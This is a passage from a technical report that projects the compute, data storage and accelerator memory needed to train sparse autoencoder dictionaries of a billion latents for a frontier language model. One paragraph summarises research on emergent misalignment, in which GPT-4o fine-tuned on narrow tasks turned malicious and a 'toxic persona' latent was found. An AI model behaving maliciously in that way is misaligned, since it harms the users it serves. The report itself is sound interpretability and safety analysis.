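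Anthropic's method also makes the full sixfold saving harder to get. OpenAI's autoencoder has exactly k active latents from the first step, while Anthropic's has no fixed number. Many more latents can be active early on, because the April recipe raised the penalty on activity gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes a workaround in related training, where the code decodes densely at first and switches to sparse decoding once few enough latents are active.

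### When to stop training

The number of tokens needed to train a dictionary depends on the goal. Researchers can aim for the lowest error that a fixed compute budget allows, or they can train a dictionary of a given size until it stops improving, which is called training to convergence.

With a fixed compute budget, training more latents means training on less text. A larger dictionary stopped early may reach a lower error than a smaller one trained to the end. Developers commonly size language models this way, and Anthropic did the same for its largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that as the budget grows, the best number of latents rises somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so the best amount of text per latent slowly falls.

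When OpenAI chose the dictionary size and token count this way for GPT-4, the error followed a power law that Gao and colleagues fitted as

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where C is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining. The exponent is so small that halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The reference dictionary takes about 960 times as much as the 16-million run. On this curve, that much extra compute removes around 44% of the error above the floor, close to the estimate of about half that OpenAI's other formula gives.

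Gao and colleagues nevertheless called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People use a language model for its predictions, so lowering its prediction error is useful. An autoencoder's reconstructions are of little use in themselves, because researchers want the latents. Error is also an unfair way to compare dictionaries of different sizes, since a low error is easier to reach when choosing k latents from a larger set.

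The paper's tests of its 16-million-latent dictionary give another reason to train for longer. They measured how well individual latents predicted the answers to yes-or-no classification tasks. Latents that did this well began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run, and scores kept improving as training continued. If a larger dictionary takes longer to reach that point, stopping where error is lowest for a given compute budget could leave many of its latents underdeveloped.

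Training to convergence takes more compute, and Gao and colleagues thought the ideal was somewhere between the two. The reference case's token budget comes from their n^0.65 law for GPT-4, which describes training to convergence. The exponent for GPT-2 small was about 0.6.

Since compute is proportional to n × T, it grows as $n^{1.65}$ for GPT-4. Doubling the dictionary multiplies the compute by about 3.1, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 45.

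The exponent is uncertain. Gao and colleagues described the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a few learning rates (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) and the token budget depends on that choice. The 16-million run never converged, so the law rests entirely on smaller dictionaries. Over a 64-fold increase in size, changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the token budget by a factor of only 1.5, which matters much less than whether the law still holds at a billion latents.

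### Why the law has to break

As dictionaries grow, the n^0.65 law leaves less and less text per latent, and the shortage affects rare features most.

The rarest features that a billion-latent dictionary should capture appear about once in a billion tokens, so each would appear about 600 times in 600 billion tokens. At OpenAI's batch size of 131,072 tokens, training would take 4.6 million steps. Each of these features would appear about once every 7,600 steps on average, nearly always on a single token in the batch. With OpenAI's original budget of 40 billion tokens, each would appear only about 40 times.

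By comparison, the rarest features that OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary can capture appear about once in 15 million tokens, so they appeared about 2,700 times during training. If the rarest feature in a dictionary of n latents appears about once every n tokens, training on T tokens gives it about T/n examples, which is also the number of tokens per latent. Under the n^0.65 law for T, this number falls as n^−0.35.

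In principle, 600 examples could be enough. Suppose that each activation containing the rare feature also contains 31 others of the same strength, pointing in unrelated directions. Averaging N such activations cancels out most of the others and leaves a vector whose cosine similarity with the feature (1 for a perfect match) is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 31/N}}$$

This gives 0.75 for 40 examples and 0.97 for 600. With 299 other features, which is closer to Anthropic's dictionaries than 31, the results are 0.34 and 0.82. By this estimate, 40 billion tokens would be too few for the rarest features, while 600 billion might be enough.

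But the calculation assumes that the activations containing the feature are already known, while an autoencoder has to find the feature without labels. A latent is trained on the feature only if its activation is among the k highest when the feature appears. Early in training, most of those k latents are likely to be ones for common features, which have been trained on far more examples.

Larger dictionaries also need smaller learning rates. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training still converges falls as 1/√n, so the maximum for a dictionary 64 times as large is an eighth as high. Under the n^0.65 law, the rarest features would get about a quarter as many examples as in the 16-million-latent run, and each example would have an eighth of the effect.

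Averaging the gradient over a batch also divides each example's contribution by 131,072. Adam, the optimiser both labs used, mostly corrects for this by dividing each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. But it adds a small constant to the divisor, and if that constant is larger than the gradients, the weights of rare latents barely change. Gao and colleagues set the constant to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many experiments and lowered it further for some of their largest runs.

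The extra objective that keeps latents alive could also interfere with learning rare features. A latent for a one-in-a-billion feature would count as dead about 99% of the time, and the objective could pull it toward some more common source of error during the thousands of steps between examples. Gao and colleagues described one activation per 10 million tokens, a hundred times the rate of such a feature, as "in some sense the minimum density" for their latents, though they thought the objective's small weight might allow lower rates.

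Anthropic later adopted a different remedy, a small penalty on latents that don't fire, and reported in January 2025 that it was extremely helpful in reducing dead ones. The penalty adds a gradient to every inactive latent, so straightforward code would make the encoder's gradient dense again and double the ideal compute to 4nd. A trick like OpenAI's for the offset could avoid most of the extra compute. The penalty pushes each latent by the same multiple of the activation on every token where it is inactive, so the code could add up those activations once per batch. Either way, the penalty encourages latents to fire but doesn't provide more examples of a rare feature.

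None of this establishes where the law stops holding. Extrapolated, it would still give each latent about 50 tokens in a trillion-latent dictionary, and it wouldn't reach one token per latent until almost $10^{17}$ latents. It presumably stops holding long before then, once the data contains too few examples of the rarest features for latents to learn them, but nobody has published the minimum number of examples a latent needs.

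Anthropic's results provide some independent evidence that the exponent must rise. If the best number of latents grows only somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, the most efficient token budget grows almost in proportion to dictionary size. That budget can't exceed the budget for convergence, because training a dictionary after it has converged is never efficient. But the convergence budget grows only as n^0.65, so the most efficient budget would eventually exceed it if both trends continued, and one of them has to change. The comparison is loose because the trends come from different models and training methods, and Templeton and colleagues warned that theirs might change at higher compute budgets.

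Gao and colleagues note that, with their weight initialisation, an infinitely large dictionary would reconstruct activations perfectly before any training, so an exponent very slightly below one could hold indefinitely. They considered this effect too slow to matter at realistic sizes.

### OpenAI's later dictionary for GPT-4o

A year after the GPT-4 run, OpenAI trained a much smaller dictionary, with 2.1 million latents, on far more text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used it to study why training GPT-4o on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code or giving bad car advice, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. They compared the model's activations before and after such training. From the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, they selected ten that strongly controlled the behaviour, including one for a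 "toxic persona".

The dictionary trained on 136 billion tokens from GPT-4o's pretraining data, without repeating any. It used 3.4 times as many tokens as the 16-million-latent GPT-4 run and had an eighth as many latents, which works out to about 65,000 tokens per latent compared with 2,400. At the reference width, training it would have taken about $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP with ideal kernels, a little under half the compute of the GPT-4 run.

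Wang and colleagues don't explain this choice, and other settings also changed. The activations came from the middle layer instead of a late one, each token had 64 active latents, and the text came in sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of 64. Still, when OpenAI wanted a dictionary for practical safety research, it chose fewer latents and much more training for each.

### Projections for a billion latents

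The four projections below are original calculations for one layer of the reference model, with $2^{30}$ latents and a width of 12,288. Each token takes $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP with ideal kernels. If OpenAI's 16 million means $2^{24}$, this dictionary has 64 times as many latents as theirs (the earlier factor of 67 used the rounded figure).

| How the token budget grows | Tokens | Tokens per latent | FLOP, ideal kernels | FLOP, dense |
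|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40 billion | 40 billion | 37 | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| As n^0.65 (reference case) | 600 billion | 560 | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| In proportion to n | 2.6 trillion | 2,400 | $6.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Same tokens per latent as the GPT-4o dictionary | 70 trillion | 65,000 | $1.8 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{28}$ |

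The highest projection is about 1,700 times the lowest, entirely because of the token budget. Since the dictionary has about a billion latents, the number of tokens per latent is also roughly the number of times a feature that occurs once per billion tokens would appear in training.

Keeping the budget at 40 billion tokens is the least plausible option. It would provide only 37 examples of each of the rarest features, so a dictionary built to find those features would probably miss most of them. The resulting $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is best treated as a lower bound on the compute needed to train a billion latents.

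The first three projections all start from a run that used 40 billion tokens and hadn't converged. A rough correction is possible from another OpenAI chart, which covers dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. These took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on their size and the learning rate. If the largest dictionary was the slowest to converge, as the growth law implies, it took 2.0 to 7.9 billion tokens. Extending this with the 0.65 exponent gives 75 to 290 billion tokens for the 16-million-latent dictionary, about two to seven times the 40 billion it was trained on.

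For the reference dictionary, the same extrapolation gives 1.1 to 4.3 trillion tokens, or $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The extrapolation could easily be wrong because it spans a 16,000-fold increase in size, and the chart's caption doesn't specify which subject model the dictionaries decompose. Still, it suggests that the 600 billion tokens in the reference case would leave the dictionary about as undertrained as OpenAI's was. Proportional growth gives 2.6 trillion tokens, which is in the middle of the extrapolated range and may be a better guess for a dictionary that converges.

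The 70-trillion-token projection is probably too high. By the corrected estimate, a dictionary of 2.1 million latents needs about 19 to 75 billion tokens to converge, so OpenAI may have trained well past that point by using 136 billion. Applying the n^0.65 law to the GPT-4o run, instead of keeping its tokens per latent constant, gives about 7.8 trillion tokens and $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

Seventy trillion tokens is also more than five times the 13 trillion assumed for the reference model's pretraining, so the dictionary's makers would have to repeat text or find more. Repetition isn't unusual in smaller runs. Gao and colleagues trained some of their comparison autoencoders on GPT-2 small with eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. But repeated passes add no new contexts for a rare latent's feature. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens has about 13,000 distinct examples in the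 whole pretraining set, however long training continues.

The reference case keeps the 600-billion-token budget because it follows the only published growth law for GPT-4. With ideal kernels, training one layer's dictionary takes $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about three-quarters of the compute assumed for pretraining the whole model. Training the dictionary to convergence would probably take two to seven times as much compute, and inefficient kernels could multiply that by up to six.

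Larger dictionaries take far more compute. If latents died at the rate suggested by Anthropic's three dictionaries, getting a billion live latents would require training 20 billion. Under the n^0.65 law, that would take about $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for one layer, even with ideal sparse kernels, which skip dead latents in every step except the encoder's scoring. A dictionary of $2^{40}$ latents, about a trillion, would take 54 trillion tokens and $1.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, more than 90,000 times the compute of the reference case.

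## Storing activations and holding the dictionary in memory

The activations used to train a dictionary can be stored on ordinary hard drives until training, but the dictionary itself has to be in the memory of the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that train it, because every step uses it. For a billion latents, researchers can replace most of the disk storage with a small amount of extra computation. The accelerator memory is harder to avoid, though finishing a run within a few months would take roughly as many chips anyway, for their speed. All projections for the reference case below are this report's own calculations.

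### The size of the training data

The storage for one layer is the token budget times the width times b, the number of bytes per component:

$$\text{storage} = T \times d \times b$$

In the reference case, storing one layer's activations for 600 billion tokens at two bytes per component takes about 15 petabytes. A hundred layers take about 1,500 petabytes.

The text takes almost no space compared with the activations. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gives figures of 2 bytes per token for text and about 8,000 for an activation. An activation in the reference case takes 24,576 bytes, so 1.2 terabytes of text produces 15,000 terabytes of activations at each layer.

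Google DeepMind has described the largest stores of activations so far. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations from several Gemma 2 models, at four bytes per component. For 8 billion tokens at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 3,584, the formula gives 104 tebibytes, close to the 100 or so they report. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, took about 110 petabytes.

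Activations from a much larger subject model don't take much space if the token budget is small. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression.

| Source of the activations | Petabytes | Relative to one reference layer |
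|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| Gemma Scope | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 110 | 7.5 |
| Reference case, one layer | 15 | 1 |
| Reference case, 100 layers | 1,500 | 100 |

A large company has therefore already stored much more activation data than one reference layer needs, and a hundred layers would take 13 times as much space as Gemma Scope 2. If the dictionaries need 2.6 trillion tokens to converge, as the proportional projection suggests, each layer would take 64 petabytes and all hundred would take 6.4 exabytes.

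Compression saved Goodfire about a quarter of the 43 terabytes its activations would have taken at two bytes per component. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training dictionaries that span several layers, can store activations at one byte per component and then compress them further. Using one byte per component would reduce storage for the hundred reference layers to about 740 petabytes, still nearly seven times the total for Gemma Scope 2.

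### Replaying a smaller store

Researchers could also store fewer activations and use each one several times. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, fixing the total number of training tokens and varying how many activations were distinct. With too few distinct activations, reconstructions were worse no matter how often training repeated them. Above a certain number, reusing stored activations worked nearly as well as using fresh ones throughout, and reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

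The saving probably disappears long before a dictionary reaches a billion latents. In the longest runs, the store had to grow in proportion to the dictionary, from 20 million activations for 16,000 latents to 160 million for 128,000, or about 1,200 activations per latent. At that rate, the reference dictionary would need 1.3 trillion different activations, more than twice its token budget. The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to their results also implies that the saving shrinks. The number of useful repeats is inversely proportional to the dictionary size raised to the power 0.526, so at a billion latents it would be less than a hundredth of its value at 128,000.

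Both extrapolations cover an 8,000-fold increase in size and rest on single training runs, so their exact figures are unreliable. A more basic limitation is that replay, like any repeated pass over the same text, adds no new examples of a rare feature. A store an eighth the size of the reference budget would hold 75 billion activations. For a feature that appears once in a billion tokens, that means about 75 examples instead of the full budget's 600. Koriagin and colleagues chose the store size by how much of the activations' variance the dictionary explained. Common features account for most of that variance, so the measure could miss losses among rare ones.

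### Computing activations as they are needed

The alternative is to run the subject model while the dictionary trains and discard each activation after use. This takes a forward pass, in which text goes through the model without the additional computation that training uses to update the weights. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text, so for the reference case it costs

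$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{600 \text{ billion}}{13 \text{ trillion}} \approx 1.5\%$$

of pretraining. If only one layer gets a dictionary, the pass can stop there and costs less. A budget of 2.6 trillion tokens would raise the figure to 6.7%.

The reference model takes about $5.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP to process a token, and training its dictionary on that token takes 49 times as much, even with ideal kernels. Saving activations for reuse could therefore cut the compute for one layer by 2% at most. The model and the dictionary take equal compute at about 22 million latents. For smaller dictionaries, producing the activations takes more compute than training on them, so storing them is much more worthwhile.

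Lieberum and colleagues, whose largest dictionaries had about a million latents, stored all their activations. They wanted to be able to retrain dictionaries with different settings, and they estimated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than producing them once more. They thought producing activations on demand would be better if disk space or reading speed was limited, or if researchers knew the right settings in advance. A team training a billion latents would have to choose its settings in advance anyway, since it could hardly afford to repeat the run.

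Activations produced on demand still need shuffling. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so a batch in reading order would cover only a few topics, which can make training unstable. To avoid this, researchers keep a buffer of activations in memory. In *Llama Scope*, the subject model fills the buffer and the dictionary trains on random draws from it. Once half the activations have been used, the model refills the buffer and the code reshuffles it.

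A fairly small buffer seems to be enough. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a reasonably uniform shuffle with a million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues also shuffled in groups of about a million and suspected that perfect shuffling wouldn't improve the results much, though they didn't test this systematically. Their batches had only 4,096 tokens, so each group supplied 244 batches. With OpenAI's batches of 131,072 tokens, a million activations would last for fewer than eight. Supplying 244 batches of that size would take a buffer of 32 million activations, or only 0.8 terabytes per layer.

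The harder problem is scheduling the layers. A single forward pass produces activations at every layer, but unless they are stored, the dictionaries for all the layers have to train at the same time to share that pass. The detector project did this with its small dictionaries. If the dictionaries train at different times, each layer needs its own pass. A hundred separate passes, each stopping at the layer it serves, would take about 78% of the compute used for pretraining. That is close to the compute for one reference dictionary, so it would add only about 1% to the compute for a hundred of them.

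### Weights and optimiser state

The encoder and decoder each have n × d weights, so the reference dictionary has

$$2 \times 2^{30} \times 12{,}288 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{13}$$

weights, or 26 trillion. All the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 together have a little over one trillion.

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists four numbers that training stores for each weight: the weight, its gradient, and the Adam optimiser's running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. Both averages use 32 bits for numerical stability. Developers also commonly keep a 32-bit master copy of each weight beside a 16-bit working copy, which brings the total to 16 bytes per weight. Storing all four numbers in 32 bits without the extra copy also takes 16 bytes.

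| Item | Bytes per weight | Reference dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 53 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 53 TB |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 106 TB |
| Average of recent gradients | 4 | 106 TB |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 106 TB |
| Total | 16 | 422 TB |

The memory for weights and optimiser state is therefore

$$16 \times 2nd = 32nd \text{ bytes}$$

It would fill about 2,200 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, or 3,000 of the 141-gigabyte Nvidia H200s used for *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights in all their experiments, because it made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate with little overhead. For the reference dictionary, this extra copy would fill another 550 of the 192-gigabyte accelerators.

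A run of this size would need thousands of accelerators for speed even if memory did not require them. If each one sustains $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, the 2,200 accelerators would take 83 days to train the reference dictionary with ideal kernels. That rate is a little under half the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's B200, which has about 192 gigabytes of memory. Lieberum and colleagues reached about half of peak with a dictionary of 131,000 latents on eight of Google's chips. If better software halved the memory needed and a team used half as many chips, training would take more than five months.

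Adam's two averages account for half the total. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the same problem in training a language model with 120 billion parameters, where the averages for 100 billion weights would take about 800 gigabytes. The paper's solution was to compress most of the weights, leave them fixed, and train small low-rank additions to them. That would suit a new dictionary poorly, because its latents start in random directions and low-rank updates would confine the changes in a billion latents to a few shared directions.

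Other methods look more suitable, such as Adafactor, which is described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Adafactor replaces the average of squared gradients with one statistic per row and one per column of each weight matrix. Every latent would keep its own statistic, which matters because rare latents have much smaller gradients than common ones. Lieberum and colleagues configured Adam to use only the current gradient, which removes the need for an average of recent ones. Combining the two would halve the memory to 211 terabytes, although nobody has published a test of the combination on a dictionary of this size.

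The code doesn't have to store most of the gradients either. A batch of 131,072 tokens with 32 active latents each can activate at most 4.2 million latents, or 0.4% of the reference dictionary. The rest have gradients of zero, except for any dead latents that receive gradients from the extra objective used to revive them.

Lower precision is riskier for Adam's running averages than for the working weights. In Gao and colleagues' settings, Adam multiplies the average of squared gradients by 0.999 at every step before adding the new value. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by at least 0.39%. When a latent is inactive, the 0.1% reduction therefore rounds back to the old value, and the average never falls. Randomised rounding can correct this on average, but it adds some noise.

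### The scores for a batch

The encoder's n scores per token, which researchers call pre-activations, also need memory. For a batch of B tokens at two bytes per score, they take

$$2 \times B \times n \text{ bytes}$$

At OpenAI's batch size, that comes to about 280 terabytes for the reference dictionary. Adding the weights and optimiser state brings the total to about 700 terabytes, which would take the memory of 3,700 accelerators to hold.

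The scores' share of the total depends on the batch size and the width but not on the number of latents. At the reference width, it is 40% for both 16 million and a billion latents. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' remark that pre-activations were "much of the memory" in practice.

Once the code has found the 32 highest scores for a token, it can discard the rest. It could therefore score 4,096 tokens at a time, which takes 8.8 terabytes, and add up the gradients from all 32 pieces of the batch before changing any weights. The result would be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

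A more thorough solution would never write out the full set of scores. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (2026) does this for an older type of network, which matches each input to its most similar unit. The code keeps a running record of the two best units and writes no table of scores to memory. A dictionary would need to track the best 32, which takes more bookkeeping. This approach could also be somewhat slower, since that code was stalled much of the time by delays within the chip and ran at less than half of the hardware's limits.

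Splitting a batch into pieces, unlike training with smaller batches, doesn't require more frequent weight updates. For each update, the accelerators have to read and rewrite most of their memory, which takes about 40 milliseconds at an assumed 8 terabytes per second. If the weights were updated every 4,096 tokens, each update would take almost as long as the 50 milliseconds needed to score those tokens. With 131,072 tokens per update, scoring takes about 1.6 seconds, so the update adds little time.

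### Dividing a two-layer network among machines

Developers usually split large language models across machines using methods that rely on the models having many layers. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on successive machines, so a two-layer network could use only two. Fully sharded data parallelism stores a slice of every layer on each machine and reassembles one whole layer at a time for computation, which works when each layer is a small part of the network. The reference encoder is half of the network and takes 26 terabytes even at two bytes per weight, far more than any accelerator can hold. Gao and colleagues found that neither method applied to their autoencoders, which had too few layers.

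Gao and colleagues divided the dictionary by latent, a form of tensor sharding. In the reference case, each of 2,200 accelerators would hold about 490,000 latents and score them for every token. One accelerator's scores aren't enough to identify the 32 highest-scoring latents overall, so all the accelerators have to exchange their best candidates. Gao and colleagues reduced this traffic by limiting each accelerator to about twice its even share of the candidates.

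The accelerators also have to combine their contributions to the reconstruction. If each one adds up its own active latents, it produces a partial reconstruction of full width, which takes 24,576 bytes per token. The GPUs in *Cross-Layer TopK* can exchange active latents instead, which takes about 192 bytes per token for 32 latents. They can do this because the code divides the encoder by latent but the decoder by activation component. Across 2,200 accelerators, however, each would hold only five or six components of every decoder column, and memory hardware reads such small pieces inefficiently. A run of that size would probably have to divide the decoder by both latent and component.

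Splitting the latents across machines still works better than giving every machine a full copy of the dictionary. In tests with *CLT-Forge*, splitting used much less memory per GPU and trained faster. Lieberum and colleagues kept full copies only for their smallest dictionaries, because machines with separate copies have to exchange complete gradients. For dictionaries that cover several layers at once, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025) split the decoder weights across many devices and kept the number of copies to a minimum.

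Communication between machines remains a weakness of such a shallow network. In a deep network, machines can often exchange one layer's results while computing another. Gao and colleagues found few opportunities for this and relied on large batches to keep the overhead down. This is another reason to split a large batch into pieces instead of training with small batches.

OpenAI's 16-million-latent run offers a rough check on these memory estimates. At the reference width, its weights and optimiser state would take 6.6 terabytes and its scores 4.4 terabytes, or about 21 gigabytes on each of 512 accelerators. About 140 chips with 80 gigabytes each could have held all of this, though OpenAI may have used more for speed. The estimate is compatible with the run, but the run doesn't closely confirm it because OpenAI didn't publish the type of chip or how full the memory was. If the chips had 80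 gigabytes and were full, the method understates the memory by a factor of nearly four. With the same number of latents per accelerator as in that run, the reference dictionary would occupy 32,768 accelerators.

### Supplying the activations

In *Llama Scope*, every GPU holds a complete copy of the subject model beside its slice of the dictionary, which is possible because the model has only 8 billion parameters. The reference model's pretraining figures imply that it uses about 270 billion parameters per token. At two bytes each, these take 540 gigabytes, so the model would have to run on a separate group of accelerators.

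That group could be fairly small. At the assumed speed, the dictionary trains on about 83,000 tokens per second. If the subject model ran as efficiently as the dictionary, 45 accelerators could supply activations at that rate. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine while saving activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which uses 32 billion parameters per token. That is about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second for each GPU, a ninth of the speed assumed here. Even at that efficiency, about 400 accelerators would be enough, less than a fifth of the number holding the dictionary.

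Reading stored activations would be no harder. Training would read one layer's activations at about 2 gigabytes per second. Lieberum and colleagues needed more than 1 gibibyte per second for a single dictionary on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, even though its activations are much smaller, because small dictionaries finish each batch quickly. They set up shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same data without each reading it from disk. Training a billion-latent dictionary takes so long per token that disk speed would matter only if many layers trained at once.

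Training all hundred layers together would require 42 petabytes of accelerator memory for the weights and optimiser state, or about 220,000 accelerators. Training them one at a time would require only 2,200 accelerators, but it would mean repeating the forward passes and would take 23 years. Training ten at a time would require 22,000 accelerators and take a little over two years.

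## Covering every layer of the model

"A billion latents across every layer" can mean a billion at each of the reference model's 100 layers, or a billion in total, which is about 11 million per layer. Anthropic wanted all the features in all layers, and OpenAI's "billions or trillions" referred to a whole frontier model, but neither company gave a number per layer, so either reading is possible. The reference case assumes a billion at each layer.

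### A billion per layer or a billion in total

The table compares the two interpretations for the reference model (all figures calculated).

| | A billion per layer | A billion in total |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per layer | 1.07 billion | 10.7 million |
| Latents in all 100 layers | 107 billion | 1.07 billion |
| Tokens, by the n^0.65 law | 600 billion | 30 billion |
| Compute for all layers, ideal kernels | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP | $7.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
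| Weights | 2,600 trillion | 26 trillion |
| Rarest concepts within reach | one in a billion tokens | one in 10 million tokens |

The larger compute total is far above the $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP assumed for pretraining, and the smaller is far below it. They differ by a factor of about 2,000 rather than 100 because smaller dictionaries also need less text. Under the $n^{0.65}$ law, compute for one layer grows as $n^{1.65}$, and $100^{1.65}$ is about 2,000. If the headline number stays at a billion, no other assumption changes the total as much. The token budgets considered earlier differ by a factor of 1,700 at most, and sparse kernels save at most a factor of six.

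A billion latents split across the layers would represent far fewer than a billion distinct concepts. Each layer's dictionary would have about as many latents as were alive in Anthropic's largest one, so by Anthropic's frequency rule, the rarest concepts it learned would appear about once in 10 million tokens. Covering more layers wouldn't add rarer concepts. Separately trained dictionaries all learn common concepts first, so the dictionaries for layers 49 and 50 would probably use many of their latents for the same cities and emotions.

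The two interpretations are the extremes of a range. Suppose a model has F distinct features and the average feature is present at p of its L layers. Each layer then has

$$n = \frac{F\,p}{L}$$

features. With F at a billion and 100 layers, n is 11 million if every feature appears at only one layer, 107 million if the average feature lasts for ten, and a billion if every feature is present throughout. A single number for the whole model therefore doesn't determine the cost of separate dictionaries without some measure of how much the layers overlap.

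### What full-layer suites have cost

Several teams have trained dictionaries at every layer of a model, though all of them are small. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on the attention output, the output of the MLP (the block that contains the layer's neurons), and the residual stream at every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They also covered three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries and more than 30 million latents, though the team thought many of the latents probably overlap.

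That total combines different models, sites and dictionary sizes. One set of the 131,072-latent dictionaries covering the residual stream at all 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter model has 5.5 million latents.

Lieberum and colleagues put the training compute at over 20% of GPT-3's, and their announcement put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree. At six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens come to $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and 20% of that is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and 15% of that is $6.5 \times 10^{22}$. The 15% excludes the compute that a larger model used to produce training labels for Gemma 2 9B, and including it would lower the percentage.

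The suite's design gives a third estimate. With dense code, training one dictionary for each listed combination of model, layer, site and size would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The team trained roughly five versions of each, with different numbers of active latents, which brings the total to $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The close match supports the $12nd$ formula for dense code.

Most of this compute went into training a variety of dictionaries. Training one 131,072-latent dictionary for the residual stream at each layer of Gemma 2 9B accounts for only about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 3% of the total. Dictionary size matters far more in the reference case, where a single billion-latent dictionary would take about 250 times the compute of the entire Gemma Scope suite, even with ideal kernels.

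Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It has a trillion or more trained parameters and covers five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, at the same three sites. According to its technical paper, every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. Residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents exist only at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The suite also includes transcoders for every layer, several kinds of multi-layer dictionary, and versions for the chat-tuned models.

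Google DeepMind hasn't published a compute total for this suite. If each dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens, as most did in the first suite, training a trillion parameters with dense code would take about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly as much as the first suite took. The true figure depends on the token counts and the exact number of parameters, which is reported as "over a trillion".

Alibaba's Qwen team took a simpler approach in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), training dictionaries only on the residual stream, at every layer of seven models. The dictionaries were usually 16 times as wide as the model's activations, but for two mixture-of-experts models the team also trained some that were 64 times as wide, with about 128,000 latents per layer.

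In June 2026, He and colleagues released a suite of dictionaries for chat-tuned Qwen3 models. It covers all three sites at every layer of the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only the residual stream at the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The dictionaries were trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens and total about 9 million latents, or 16 million if versions with different sparsity count separately. They report no compute total, but the design implies about $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP with dense code, under 4% of Gemma Scope's.

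| Subject model and suite | Layers | Latents per layer | Latents in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues | 28 | 65,536 | 1.8 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B, *Qwen-Scope* | 64 | 81,920 | 5.2 million |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 | 131,072 | 5.5 million |
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma Scope 2 | 62 | 262,144 | 16 million |
| Reference model, a billion in total | 100 | 10.7 million | 1.07 billion |
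| Reference model, a billion per layer | 100 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion |

The table counts one residual-stream dictionary per layer, using the largest size available at every layer. The largest set, for Gemma 3 27B, has about as many latents across all 62 layers as OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary has at a single layer. Even a billion latents in total across the layers would require 41 times as many per layer as the Gemma set has.

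Layers may also need dictionaries of different sizes. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that reconstructions of the residual stream preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, poorly in the next few, and increasingly well after that. At the attention outputs, the 65,000-latent dictionaries were less reliable than the 16,000-latent ones at the same sparsity. The reference case gives every layer the same number of latents.

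### Features that last for many layers

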